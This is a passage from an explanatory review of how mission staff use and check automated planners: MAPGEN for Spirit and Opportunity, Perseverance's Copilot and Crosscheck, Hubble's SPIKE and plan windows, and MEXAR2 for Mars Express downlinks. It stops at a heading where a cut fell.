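Bresina and colleagues report that the "plan everything" command produced plans that were close to optimal in the number of observations they contained, but that operators rarely used it, for two reasons.

The plans tended to have no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting. A scientist might ask why a panorama was scheduled for 15:00 when the light was better at noon. If an arbitrary choice twenty steps earlier in the search had moved the panorama away from noon, the operator could not explain the timing or easily tell whether noon was possible. The plans were also often worse than they needed to be in ways that neither the model nor the priorities covered.

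Scientists could state only absolute limits. They could require three pictures of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. A plan with the pictures only 30 minutes apart fully met these limits. An operator could get a better spacing by repeatedly tightening the limits and replanning, but Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and primitive.

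Stating preferences would also have raised the problem of how to combine them. Suppose one plan satisfies two scientists' preferences by 60% each, and another satisfies them by 100% and 40%. A rule based on the total score favours the second plan, while one based on the lowest score favours the first. The developers considered both rules and two others. Bresina, Khatib and McGann (2006), in *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences*, then studied methods that stop short of an exhaustive search, because operators could not wait long for the extra calculation.

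Operators therefore mostly used "plan selected". They picked a few related requests, had MAPGEN fit them in, checked and adjusted the result, then moved on to the next few. According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating this gave a plan similar to what "plan everything" produced, but the operators found the process more intuitive. They had watched the plan being built and made some of the choices themselves. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which helped when a meeting had a fixed start time.

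This account comes from MAPGEN's own developers, who give no count of how often anyone used each command. It is still fairly convincing, since they had built "plan everything" and had no obvious reason to play down its success. It's harder to tell how much each of the two reasons mattered, because no one tested them separately. A program that knew the scientists' preferences might have produced plans that were easier to defend, even without explaining them better, but operators might also have distrusted a very good plan that they could not explain.

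Planning activities in small groups also had a drawback. Each operation started from the current plan, including all the orderings MAPGEN had already chosen. Bresina and Morris note that these earlier commitments could make a later request fail. The operator then faced the question of why an activity that seemed like it should fit did not.

### Explanations that were too long to read

Operators could in principle have used MAPGEN to answer that question. When a new activity made the network inconsistent, the program extracted a minimal nogood, a set of conflicting constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Operators found nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, where the conflicts involved only the scientists' own constraints on whole activities. During plan building, only the developers used them, for debugging.

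Bresina and colleagues write that the nogoods encountered during planning could involve hundreds of constraints, and that it was obviously impractical to expect an operator under time pressure to read one. Much of the length came from unhelpful detail. If the duration of an observation contributed to the conflict, the nogood listed every small step the program had used to calculate it. A nogood could also include constraints from distant parts of the plan, connected by expedient orderings that the operator had never seen.

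The developers proposed compressing nogoods in two stages. They first replaced the internal steps of an activity with its total duration, then merged runs of durations and daily constraints into single statements. On examples from the mission, this typically made a nogood ten times shorter, so a conflict of 300 constraints would shrink to about 30. A person could study that many in a few quiet minutes, but it was still a lot to take in during a planning shift. A merged statement could also be confusing, so the developers wanted operators to be able to expand it again.

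In a case that Bresina and Morris took from the mission, a long nogood had a simple cause. An operator wanted to add an X-ray spectrometer measurement to a plan that already had one, followed by a reading with the arm's Mössbauer spectrometer. An orbiter was also due overhead for a relay pass. The nogood had 49 constraints in the mission's model and 30 in a simplified version of it. Compression left nine, a reduction closer to fivefold in this case.

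Together, the nine constraints required more time than was available before the relay pass. The new measurement needed 8 hours 39 minutes and the existing one 8 hours 11 minutes. Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer took almost four minutes, and this had to end at least seven minutes before the pass. The total was 17 hours, but the pass came 12 hours 28 minutes after the start of the plan, so the plan was about four and a half hours too long.

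The Mössbauer spectrometer could not be on during the relay pass, and MAPGEN had happened to put the spectrometer first. The scientists had not asked for that order. This expedient constraint caused the whole conflict, and the operator would not have been able to see it on the screen.

Bresina and Morris wrote software that turned such a nogood into a short text in two parts. The first part stated that, to make room for the new activity, the existing X-ray measurement would have to start no earlier than 31,159 seconds into the plan. The second stated that the planner's orderings kept the measurement from starting later than 14,794 seconds. The operator still had to convert these times from seconds.

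The software also looked for a small set of activities whose removal would get rid of every arbitrary ordering in the nogood. Here, the set contained only the Mössbauer reading, so the software recommended that the operator return it to the hopper, insert the new X-ray measurement and then plan the Mössbauer reading again. This worked without losing any observations, because MAPGEN now put the Mössbauer reading after the relay pass. Bresina and Morris write that both X-ray measurements then fitted before the pass, but by their figures the two took almost 17 hours, so the second must have continued through the pass.

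If the fix failed, the operator could suspend the planner's orderings, drag the activities apart by hand and then restore the rules. If that failed too, something probably had to be dropped, and choosing what to drop required scientific judgement.

Bresina and Morris ran the software on a stand-alone copy of MAPGEN and had not done a user study to measure how much it would help, partly because the few people who could have taken part were busy running missions. They were still collecting cases to find out how often the recommendations worked, and the software did not test a recommendation before offering it. They had also concentrated on conflicts that appeared as soon as an activity's constraints entered the network. It is harder to explain why an activity fits in none of several gaps, because each gap has its own nogood.

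Operators had other questions that MAPGEN could not answer, such as which observations would have to be dropped for the rover to drive further, or which parts of a large panorama would fit when the whole did not. Researchers still study such questions. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) gives rover missions as one example of where they arise.

### The estimate of 20 to 40% more science

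The best-known figure about MAPGEN is that it increased the science from the rovers by 20 to 40%. SpaceNews reported this estimate in 2004, attributing it to mission personnel as relayed by the lead developer, Kanna Rajan, and his team. The article gives no baseline, so it is unclear whether the staff were comparing the rovers with an earlier mission or with the same rovers using plans made by hand.

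A comparison with an earlier mission could not separate the planner's effect from the effect of differences in the vehicles and their instruments. A comparison with hand planning would isolate the planner's effect better, but the staff would have had to guess how much science they could have planned without MAPGEN. It is also unclear whether the staff meant more observations, more hours of instrument use or more valuable results. These do not always increase together, as the operators' experience with "plan everything" showed. The estimate also cannot show whether the plans became safer or easier to review.

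The estimate of 20 to 40% is best read as the staff's impression that the gain was substantial. It did not come from a test that isolated MAPGEN's contribution by giving two groups of operators the same requests and deadline, with MAPGEN for one group and APGEN alone for the other. Some gain is plausible, because an operator who does not have to fix every rule violation by hand can try more versions of a plan before the meeting.

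*Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) provides firmer evidence that the mission depended on the software. It reports that the two rovers' teams had produced nearly 2,000 plans with their planning tools in just over two years.

### What replaced MAPGEN

Aghevli and colleagues were by then building planning software for the Phoenix lander and Curiosity. They could draw on specialists in human-computer interaction who had watched the work on Spirit and Opportunity for 90 days. The main lesson was that operators wanted more control than MAPGEN gave them. They found it disconcerting when activities jumped around for no apparent reason, even when the change fixed a broken rule.

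In the new design, the operator could place an activity almost anywhere, and the program listed the resulting violations and tried to explain them. It repaired the plan only when the operator selected "Fix Violations". It then highlighted the activities it had moved, and the operator could undo the changes.

Aghevli and colleagues also let operators keep a plan that the model classed as invalid, because staff sometimes authorised exceptions to a rule and sometimes found mistakes in the model that nobody had time to correct during a shift. MAPGEN had never allowed this, because EUROPA could not calculate the effects of a change in a plan that already contained a violation. Its developers had designed a way to switch rules off and on again, but never got the chance to build it. Keeping invalid plans gives reviewers more work, since they have to check whether each remaining violation is an authorised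 exception or an oversight.

The developers also wanted the mission's tools to use consistent descriptions of what the rover could do. For Spirit and Opportunity, mission staff described the rovers' activities in a file called the Activity Dictionary, while a planning expert separately wrote the model that MAPGEN used, and the two often didn't match. For Curiosity, the developers intended to generate the model directly from the dictionary. For Phoenix, they left out the spacecraft model and had EUROPA's successor check and repair only the timing constraints, while a JPL program handled many of the other checks.

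Bresina and Morris (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, write that lessons from MAPGEN influenced the design of MSLICE, Curiosity's planning tool. According to *MSLICE Science Activity Planner for the Mars Science Laboratory Mission*, scientists and engineers used MSLICE to look at the rover's data and to jointly develop, model and validate the rover's activities. In 2006, Aghevli and colleagues expected Curiosity to rely on automated planning far more than Phoenix, including to fix flight rule violations.

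Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, name Spirit and Opportunity's mission as the only earlier NASA rover mission with this kind of automated scheduling. On the others, they write, science planners spent a lot of time arranging the activities by hand and making sure that the schedule met every constraint.

For Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, JPL went back to generating the schedule with software. Copilot, the ground scheduler, uses the same basic method as the scheduler designed to run later on the rover's slow processor. It takes activities in order of priority, places each one if it can, and never moves one it has already placed. It can therefore miss a schedule that would have fitted everything in. But when an activity can't be placed, the cause is easier to trace, because everything of higher priority is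 already fixed.

A companion program, Crosscheck, traces the failure. It reruns the scheduler on part of the priority list, then on a larger part if the failed activity fits or a smaller part if it doesn't. Each run halves the range, so for a list of 64 it takes about six runs to find the first point at which the activity no longer fits. Crosscheck then compares the times each kind of constraint allows. For example, an activity might have to start before 11:00 but also wait for another that ends at 11:30. Crosscheck reports that no start time satisfies both constraints, and the science planner can widen the window or try to get the other activity done earlier.

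With realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never found a conflict of this sort that involved more than three constraints. Comparing this with MAPGEN's hundreds is somewhat unfair, because Crosscheck merges all constraints of one type before it counts them, while a raw MAPGEN nogood lists every small link. The count also excludes energy shortages. Many activities together can cause a shortage, so Crosscheck lists the activities that used energy up to a given time, starting with those that used the most, and the science planner decides which to change.

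Agrawal and colleagues point out that when a scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, people can usually spot the missing constraint because they can see the activity on the screen. They have much less information to work from when an activity is absent. During development, science planners met every week to build test plans and work out why activities had failed. They could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change. These are the developers' impressions from before the landing, with no figures for how long a diagnosis took or how often it was wrong. Users also had to understand how Copilot worked to interpret some of the displays, and new users were going to need in-depth training before they could use the system for operations on Mars.

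## Reviewing Hubble schedules in two stages

A Mars rover's plan covered a few sols, so one operator could build it in small pieces and defend all of it at a meeting. The Hubble Space Telescope needs a schedule that covers more than a year. Staff at the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) split this work into two stages. Long-range planners use an automated planner called SPIKE to give each observation a range of weeks. Short-term schedulers then set the exact schedule one week at a time.

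### Thousands of observations on a 95-minute orbit

Johnston's *Spike* puts the load at 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year. Other counts are lower because they use larger units. Adler's *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era* describes a plan of 2,000 to 2,500 "visits", most of which last one to five orbits.

Hubble circles Earth about every 95 minutes, and Earth can block the view of a target for up to 40 minutes of each orbit, according to Miller's *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope*. The telescope must not point too close to the Sun, the Moon or the sunlit side of Earth. Some instruments cannot work in the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region of high radiation that Hubble often crosses. Each observation also needs guide stars to hold the telescope steady. Frontier Fields' *How Hubble Observations Are Scheduled* (2014) explains that computers choose two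 guide stars for each pointing from a catalogue of almost a billion. Astronomers add their own constraints, such as repeating an observation at set intervals to follow a star whose brightness changes.

Staff cannot calculate all of this a year ahead because, as Giuliano of STScI points out, Hubble's exact position in its orbit is predictable only a few months in advance. The calculation was also slow at first. *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992) reports an estimate that the first scheduling program would have needed more than three weeks to schedule one week of observations.

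### Suitability over time

SPIKE gives every possible start time a number called its suitability. A suitability of 0 means the observation can't start then, 1 is the normal value, and numbers in between mark times that are allowed but less desirable. The same scale therefore covers hard constraints and preferences. Miller and Johnston explain that SPIKE multiplies the suitabilities from different constraints. In this invented example, an observation has three constraints and four candidate weeks.

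| Week | Distance from the Sun | Roll angle of the telescope | Stray light | Combined suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Week 1 is impossible because the target is too close to the Sun, and ideal values for the other two constraints cannot make up for that. Week 3 is best, but moving the observation to week 4 lowers the score by only 0.03. If another observation can use only week 3, the planner should give it that week.

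Constraints between observations work the same way. If a second observation must come at least 90 days after the first, scheduling the first in week 4 sets the suitability of the second to 0 for about the next 13 weeks.

A combined value does not show how each constraint affected it, so SPIKE's screen could also display the constraints separately. For week 2, a planner would see that the roll angle had halved the suitability, and could ask the astronomer whether the angle really mattered. People had also chosen some of the numbers. Miller describes suitability as a way to express "human value judgements", so a reviewer who dislikes a valid plan may be disagreeing with a 0.5 that someone else entered.

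### Repairing a schedule that breaks the rules

Johnston describes how SPIKE builds a complete schedule that breaks some constraints, then repairs it. It starts with the observations that have the fewest good options and puts each in the week with the fewest conflicts, breaking ties by suitability. To repair the schedule, it repeatedly picks the observation with the most conflicts and moves it to the week where it has the fewest.

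Suppose each week has room for one long observation. The program's first guess puts long observations A and B in week 1 and C in week 2, but B is supposed to come after C. B has two conflicts, one with A over room and one with C over order, while A and C have one each. The program therefore picks B and moves it to week 3, where it has no conflicts, and the schedule is then consistent.

Minton and colleagues call this rule the min-conflicts heuristic. They found it by studying a neural network that scheduled Hubble observations surprisingly well. They concluded that the network did well because it always worked on a complete schedule, which contains more information about where the problems are than a partial one. The simple rule then replaced the network.

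Repair could not fit everything, because STScI deliberately accepted about 30% more observations than the telescope had time for. After a set amount of effort, SPIKE removed observations that were still in conflict. It favoured removing those with low priority, many conflicts or poorly suited times. It then filled any gaps from the pool of unscheduled observations. Johnston says researchers had studied this last phase very little, although it determined which astronomers had to wait.

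Planners typically ran the search many times and adopted the best result, judged by the number of observations, the total observing time and the sum of the suitabilities. A schedule with a good total could still place one observation at a poor time, so planners also needed ways to change individual placements. They could lock an observation in its week, or force one into the schedule and see which constraints it broke and which other observations were involved. They could then return those other observations to the pool.

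### Why assigning a single week failed

At first, the long-range plan assigned each observation to a single week. Planners did much of this by hand. For some of the earliest observations, they displayed one proposal at a time and picked weeks with high suitability. According to Johnston, by the time Hubble had been in orbit for 18 months, they had used SPIKE only once to generate a true long-term schedule.

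One reason was that the proposals kept changing. STScI had expected astronomers to change about 10% of them after submission, but they changed close to 100%. Hubble's main mirror turned out to have the wrong shape, which forced many astronomers to revise their observations, and nearly every instrument behaved unexpectedly. Each change sent a proposal back to the beginning of the process and could waste the checks that staff had already made.

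Assigning observations to single weeks would have caused trouble even if proposals had been stable. Giuliano describes a dilemma that lasted for the first four observing cycles. If planners filled each week exactly to capacity, the short-term schedulers lacked the right mixture of observations to pack it tightly. If they assigned more than would fit, the schedulers could pack the week well, but someone had to find a new week for the leftover observations.

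Miller reports that, in practice, filling each week well required planning about 100% more work than the telescope could do, so roughly half of the work had to be moved. *Observing with HST III* (1994) calls this approach "unacceptably unstable". Reviewing such a plan was also of limited use, because even after a planner had checked that an observation suited its week, there was about a 50% chance that it would be moved.

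### Plan windows

STScI's solution was to assign each observation a plan window, a period of several weeks in which the observatory would do its best to carry it out. *Observing with HST III* describes windows of eight weeks for most observations, and Giuliano gives a range of four to eight weeks. A window can have gaps, and the windows of different observations overlap.

The overlap gives the weekly scheduler a choice of observations without overfilling the plan. Suppose a telescope can make ten observations a week, ten new four-week windows open every week, and schedulers spread the work evenly over each window. At the start of any week, ten observations have just become available, and 7.5, 5 and 2.5 remain on average from the three previous weeks. The scheduler can choose ten from a pool of 25, although the plan as a whole contains no more than the telescope can do.

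In initial studies, Miller found that more than 95% of observations took place within their windows, even when the windows were only four weeks long. Some of this improvement came about because a four-week window is easier to hit than a particular week. But astronomers mainly needed an approximate date to arrange observations with other telescopes and plan their own work, so a reliable four-week window was more useful to them than a particular week that was unreliable.

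The windows also changed what people had to inspect each day. Giuliano explains that SPIKE ran every night to incorporate the day's changes, but normally kept every existing window. It moved a window automatically once an earlier observation in a linked series had taken place. If a change in the constraints ruled out part of a window, SPIKE measured how much was left.

Suppose the threshold is 50%. If an eight-week window loses two weeks, 75% remains, and SPIKE trims it to six weeks. If it loses five weeks, less than half remains, and SPIKE either replans the observation from scratch or leaves it without a window and marks it for attention, depending on a setting. SPIKE also marks observations whose files are missing or cause an error, but keeps their old windows so that one bad file doesn't stop the run.

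Planners could therefore start with the marked observations instead of rereading thousands of windows. This saves a great deal of work, but somebody has to follow up on the marks. Otherwise, an observation with a broken file can keep a window that no longer suits it.

### From an astronomer's proposal to a command load

Several groups of people check an observation before Hubble carries it out.

| Stage | Who checks | What they look for |
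|---|---|---|
| Detailed proposal | The astronomer, a program coordinator and often a contact scientist | Errors, unsafe exposures, missing guide stars, needless constraints |
| Long-range plan | Long-range planners | Workable windows, crowded periods, competing priorities |
| Weekly calendar | Short-term schedulers | Exact order and timing, time lost between observations, urgent visits |
| Command loads | Flight operations staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center | Whether the loads are fit to send |

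The program coordinator helps the astronomer turn an accepted proposal into one the telescope can execute. The contact scientist is an instrument specialist. Software had already caught simple mistakes such as typing errors, but Miller and Johnston report that SPIKE and a companion program found more problems when the programs calculated real viewing times. Often, the astronomer had unintentionally made requests that could not all be met. Staff then relaxed a constraint or found another way to make the observation.

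Contact scientists also protect the hardware. MacKenty's *HST Rapid Response Observations White Paper* (2018) calls their reviews the primary protection for Hubble's high-voltage detectors, which a bright star can permanently damage. STScI staff check every observation that uses those detectors. But under STScI's *HST Proposal Implementation and Execution*, the astronomer is responsible for avoiding objects that are too bright, and the institute does not repeat observations lost for this reason.

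The long-range planners then find a window. MacKenty says they depend on SPIKE to balance the whole year, but that the last few weeks involve "significant manual intervention" as people weigh competing priorities. When two observations need the same time, planners consult the Hubble mission office.

The short-term schedulers, whom Adler also calls "calendar builders", start 11 days before the week begins. They receive more visits than will fit and a note of which ones must go ahead. On Thursday and Friday, they put the visits in order, allowing for the time Hubble takes to turn and find its guide stars. Early the following week, they adjust the calendar to the confirmed times when relay satellites can carry Hubble's signals. Software turns the calendar into commands, and STScI sends these to Goddard on Thursday. The first commands go up to Hubble on Sunday.

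Until 2011, controllers at Goddard worked around the clock and sent up the commands themselves, about four times a day. *Automation of Hubble Space Telescope Mission Operations*, by Burley, Gouler and colleagues, describes how software took over routine transmission that June. Staff then worked office hours and stayed on call. If a load of commands failed to reach Hubble in time, the telescope would shut down into a protective mode. Engineers therefore extended the period for sending one type of load from about three and a half hours to about 24, which gave staff time to come in and fix a problem.

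In the first year, about 0.1% of observations lost any data. The automated transmission therefore worked well, but this figure does not measure the quality of the schedules, because a badly planned observation can still return all its data.

### A supernova in June 2017

MacKenty illustrates these checks with a timed record of an urgent request. At 9:08 on a Monday, an astronomer asked for Hubble to observe a nearby supernova within five days, and submitted the details twelve minutes later.

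The schedulers began to rework the calendar at 13:00, before the contact scientist had finished the review. At 14:45, the astronomer sent in a revised version in response to the review. The contact scientist approved it 23 minutes later, and by 15:25 the program coordinator had marked the visits as ready for flight. Starting early saved time, but the schedulers risked having to redo their work if the review changed the length or timing of the visits.

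They finished the calendar at 13:00 on Tuesday, and the commands reached Goddard at 18:00. Staff there worked outside their normal hours and approved the load at 19:15. Hubble began the observation early on Thursday, 68 hours after the request.

Goddard's approval took 75 minutes, although MacKenty allows four hours for it when estimating the fastest possible response. The flight staff could hardly have reconsidered every observation in that time, so they presumably checked that the load was safe and complete and relied on STScI for the rest.

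### Weighing priority against disruption

An urgent observation usually displaces another one, and someone has to decide whether the change is worth it. Before Hubble's launch, Sponsler and Johnston of STScI proposed a way to quantify this decision in *An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity*. They used separate scores for how urgently an observation needed a new place and how much of the schedule would have to change.

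The urgency score was the product of several fractions. Suppose an observation belongs to a linked group of three and a proposal of ten, with two of the group and eight of the proposal on the schedule. It has high priority, which counts as 1, and the weekly scheduler has rejected it twice, which counts as 1/2. Its score is 2/3 × 8/10 × 1 × 1/2, or about 0.27. The score would be 0.53 after one rejection and zero after three.

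This formula favours finishing experiments that are nearly complete, which makes scientific sense. Taken literally, however, it gives zero to any proposal with nothing yet on the schedule. It also penalises observations that are repeatedly passed over, whereas today's schedulers favour observations whose windows are about to close, especially those left over from an earlier cycle.

The disruption score was the share of observations that had to move, or 1 if any observation lost its place altogether. Sponsler and Johnston compared two search methods on a test problem with 30 groups of observations and 60 weeks. Over 50 trials each, mean disruption was 0.139 for a quick search and 0.038 for an exhaustive one. They thought the gain too small to justify the extra computing, although it was a reduction of more than two-thirds. They tested only one problem, and the results varied widely between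 trials.

In practice, STScI has relied on rules and discussion. MacKenty describes a policy that classes any request with less than three weeks' notice as disruptive. For one yearly cycle, it allowed astronomers eight such requests from the proposals approved in advance, and no more than one with under two days' notice. The limit forces people to consider the disruption before they ask. Senior staff sometimes make the final decision on a request only after schedulers have worked out which observations it would displace.

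Major disruptions occurred about once every six weeks. Schedulers placed the first visit within 21 days for 143 (88%) of the 162 requests to activate such observations over five cycles. MacKenty also found that schedulers tended to put urgent visits at the start of a week, since rebuilding next week's calendar is easier than interrupting the one already running.

### How much time Hubble spends observing

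Before launch, engineers estimated that Hubble could spend at most 35% of its time observing. Giuliano reports that it later sustained over 50%, and says that splitting scheduling into long-range and short-term stages helped. This compares a forecast with a result, so it does not show how much the plan windows contributed. Staff had also learned to operate the telescope better, and some steps, such as finding targets, took less time than expected.

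*Managing Hubble Science*, an article on Space.com, gives 3,000 hours a year for scientific observations, or only 34% of the year. The two sources probably count different activities as observing, or describe the telescope in different conditions.

In 2009, long-range planners changed their process to make better use of observations that could run while Hubble crossed the South Atlantic Anomaly. Adler says this gained three or four orbits a week, or up to 300 hours a year. Hubble completes about 106 orbits a week, so the gain was 3% to 4%. These are the staff's own figures, but they provide a clearer comparison because they concern one specific change.

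There is less evidence on errors. *The Planning and Scheduling of HST* (Taylor, Chance and colleagues, 2002) credits improved software and procedures with "exceptionally clean command loads", but gives no error rate from before or after the improvements.

### Hubble and Webb today

STScI now plans observations for the James Webb Space Telescope in the same two stages. *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb* (Reid, 2025) reports around 10,000 observations per cycle. After astronomers learn that they have won telescope time, planners typically need at least ten weeks to build a long-range plan, which assigns observation windows over the next 12 to 18 months. They aim to fill about 80% of the available time and leave the rest for observations that come up during the year.

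The long-range group has seven people and the short-term group has nine, with one person in both. They also support a third telescope, Roman. Other staff maintain the software and support operations.

Astronomers whose observations fall late in the plan often ask for an earlier date. Planners refuse unless there is a compelling scientific reason, because moving one observation forward displaces others and makes the plan less efficient. They also discourage astronomers from adding constraints after acceptance. Hubble has had less room for such changes since 2024, when it began working with fewer gyroscopes and could reach only about half of the sky at any time. STScI now spreads Hubble's observations over 24 months instead of 12.

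When an observation fails, Hubble waits for the next one on its timetable, while Webb moves on to the next target it can observe, so Webb's approved plan sets the order of observations more than their times. But if the next observation must coincide with a planet passing in front of its star, Webb cannot start early and may sit idle. About 30% of Webb's time goes to planets around other stars, and most of those observations depend on exact timing. Schedulers therefore revise Webb's weekly plan frequently, even though the telescope can make some adjustments itself.

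Hubble can also respond to requests faster than MacKenty thought realistic in 2018, when he put the practical limit at 36 to 48 hours. Reid reports that it recently began observing a possible kilonova, an explosion from merging stars, just under 24 hours after the request. This required a nearly finished proposal and well-timed satellite contacts. Rebuilding the schedule for such requests often keeps schedulers and instrument teams working around the clock.

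### What the two stages catch

Hubble never has an exact schedule for the whole year. Long-range planners review windows, and the people who check exact times review one week at a time. This works because a mistake in a window is usually easy to correct. SPIKE can estimate the effect of the South Atlantic Anomaly months ahead only as an average. If the exact calculation later shows that an observation does not fit, the weekly scheduler leaves it out and the planners find another week. A mistake is more serious for an observation with only one opportunity a year, and STScI warns astronomers that they share the risk.

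Planners have to interpret the weekly scheduler's rejections, because only some of them point to a fault in the long-range plan. Sponsler and Johnston list several causes, including deliberate overfilling, a change in the predicted orbit and poor choices by the weekly scheduling program itself. SPIKE was to receive only a rudimentary explanation with each rejection. A planner who just moved the observation to another week could miss a problem that would recur there.

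Errors that cause no conflict are harder to catch. If an astronomer enters the wrong coordinates for a galaxy, the observation may still have good guide stars, a suitable window and a safe exposure. It can pass both stages because the later reviewers see only a valid request. An unsuitable guide star can also go unnoticed. Burley and colleagues say Hubble most often failed to lock on to a guide star because it was really a pair of stars, which a scheduler could not see from the calendar.

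A few percent of Hubble's observations fail. STScI attributes some failures to guide star problems, instrument faults and periods when the telescope had shut down to protect itself. A smaller number have no clear cause, and the institute's checks of the data may miss them. Astronomers have 90 days to report these and ask a review board for a repeat. The board usually agrees if the telescope or the institute was at fault, but not if the astronomer supplied the wrong coordinates.

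## Choosing among generated downlink plans for Mars Express

Mars Express, the European Space Agency's first mission to another planet, reached Mars in December 2003 and was still working more than 20 years later (Cardesin-Moinelo, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024, *Mars Express*). Its antenna and instruments are fixed to its body, so it normally points either at Mars to observe or at Earth to send data, and it has to store its observations and send them later.

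Mission planners at the European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) in Darmstadt, Germany, decide when Mars Express sends which data. From February 2005, they used an automated planner called MEXAR2 that generated the whole downlink plan, and their work shifted towards adjusting its settings and comparing the results. Rover operators had distrusted fully automatic plans. One likely reason for the difference is that a downlink plan has a much simpler purpose, getting the data to Earth before newer data overwrite them.

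### Full stores and short windows

The spacecraft's memory is divided into packet stores. Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues explain in *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning* that each instrument has one store for its science data, except the camera, which has two. Housekeeping data, which show the condition of the spacecraft, go into separate stores. The science stores each hold between 300 Mbit and 4 Gbit, or about two days of typical observations. When one is full, new data overwrite the oldest.

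The spacecraft can send data from only one store at a time, an operation that planners call a dump. Some downlink windows last several hours and others less than 30 minutes, because the spacecraft turns away to observe or passes behind Mars. The data rate ranged from 28 to 182 kilobits per second, depending on the distance to Earth, so a gigabit could take from an hour and a half to ten hours to send.

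Let *L* be the amount of data in a store before a downlink window, *s* the amount sent during the window and *p* the amount the instrument records before the next one. The store then holds *L* + *p* − *s* before the next window, and no data is lost as long as this is at most the store's capacity, *C*. All the stores share the window, so the total they send, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + …, cannot exceed *r* × *t*, where *r* is the data rate and *t* the length of the window.

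In this invented example, the camera's data store holds up to 1,000 Mbit and the spectrometer's holds up to 500 Mbit. They start with 600 and 300 Mbit of data, respectively. The first downlink window lasts 100 minutes at 100 kilobits per second, enough to send 600 Mbit. Each instrument then records another 300 Mbit. A second 100-minute window uses a larger antenna on Earth and can carry 900 Mbit.

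| Plan for the first window | Sent from camera store | Sent from spectrometer store | Camera store before second window | Spectrometer store before second window | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 600 | 0 | 300 (30% full) | 500 (100% full) | 100 |
| Mostly camera | 500 | 100 | 400 (40% full) | 500 (100% full) | 0 |
| Even split | 300 | 300 | 600 (60% full) | 300 (60% full) | 0 |

Sending only camera data causes the spectrometer store to overwrite 100 Mbit, because it then needs room for 600 Mbit and has only 500. This plan can still look sensible, since the camera store holds the most data and the plan uses the whole window. The other two plans save everything, because the second window can carry the remaining 900 Mbit.

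The "mostly camera" plan and the even split have different results if the forecast is wrong. Rabenau and colleagues write that some instruments' data volumes differed from predictions by 10% or more because of how their software compresses data. If the spectrometer records 330 Mbit instead of the predicted 300, the "mostly camera" plan loses 30 Mbit. The even split loses nothing, but 200 Mbit of camera data reach Earth one window later.

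### How MEXAR2 finds a plan

Researchers at the Institute for Cognitive Science and Technology in Rome developed MEXAR2. The program first sets how much data to send from each store in each window, then turns these amounts into dump commands (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006, *MEXAR2*).

The program first schedules the dumps of housekeeping data, using a backtracking search. Engineers need these data daily to check that the spacecraft is safe, so each housekeeping store has to be emptied in a single dump by the end of the day.

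For the science data, it solves a maximum-flow problem, which means finding how much can pass through a network of pipes of limited width. Data enter the network when an instrument records them and leave through a downlink window. Each store's capacity limits how much data can wait there, and each window's capacity limits how much can leave. In the example, at most 500 Mbit can wait in the spectrometer store before the second window, so at least 100 Mbit must leave through the first. If the maximum flow equals the total amount of data to send, a plan without losses exists, and the flow gives the amounts to send in each window.

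If the flow falls short, the program tries another arrangement of the housekeeping dumps. If none works, it still produces a plan because the mission needs one. The mission planner therefore has to check the finished plan for data loss.

Maximum flow alone cannot choose between the two lossless plans in the table. MEXAR2 therefore has an optional setting for robustness, which Cesta and colleagues define as keeping a specified amount of space free in each store. The program repeats the flow calculation to flatten the peaks in memory use. The even split keeps 40% of each store free, while the "mostly camera" plan leaves no free space for the spectrometer. *Improving Robustness of Spacecraft Downlink Schedules* (Oddi and Policella, 2007) is devoted to this problem of planning dumps under uncertainty.

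A robust plan isn't always the best one, because it may delay data that scientists want soon or require more commands, which take longer to send to the spacecraft. Planners could reduce the number of commands by having the program group small batches of data. In a test on 31 days of real data, grouping cut the longest daily plan from 57 commands to 34 and the calculation time from 209 seconds to 22.

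### What the planner sees and approves

A planning period usually lasted 28 days, with an average of four ground station passes a day and sometimes more than 400 observation requests. The planner loaded these requests and the downlink windows, and entered how much data the stores already held. The planner could then set the priority of each store, the level of robustness and the shortest dump worth making, or require a dump on a particular day.

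The program returned a report for each store with the amounts recorded, sent, left on board and lost. For the "camera only" plan, the planner would see a loss of 100 Mbit without checking individual dumps. A detailed list gave the time, data rate and volume of every dump. Another file listed unused parts of the windows, which the operations team could use to resend data after a failed transmission.

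The planner could also change the settings and run the program again. MEXAR2 kept the plans for each period in a table with their settings and quality scores, and the planner could open any plan to see its report. According to Cesta and colleagues, planners had previously been satisfied with a single solution. With several, they could see the drawbacks of greater robustness, such as extra commands.

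If every plan lost data, the observations were probably the cause. Planners could find the crowded days in advance and negotiate with the scientists to move an observation, so reviewing the downlink plan also helped them review the science plan.

The report's accuracy depended on its forecasts. The amount of camera data depends partly on what the camera photographs, so a plan based on a low estimate could show no losses and still overwrite an image. A planner who expected an unusually large image could ask for more free space. The standard request format also had no way to describe the camera's second store, so planners had to work around this by supplying a rule that added data to that store whenever the camera made an observation.

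Once satisfied with a plan, the planner passed it to ESOC's mission planning system, which turned it into a request for spacecraft operations. Rabenau and colleagues mention no separate approval meeting. The planner who chose the settings seems to have also been the plan's main reviewer.

### From prototype to daily use

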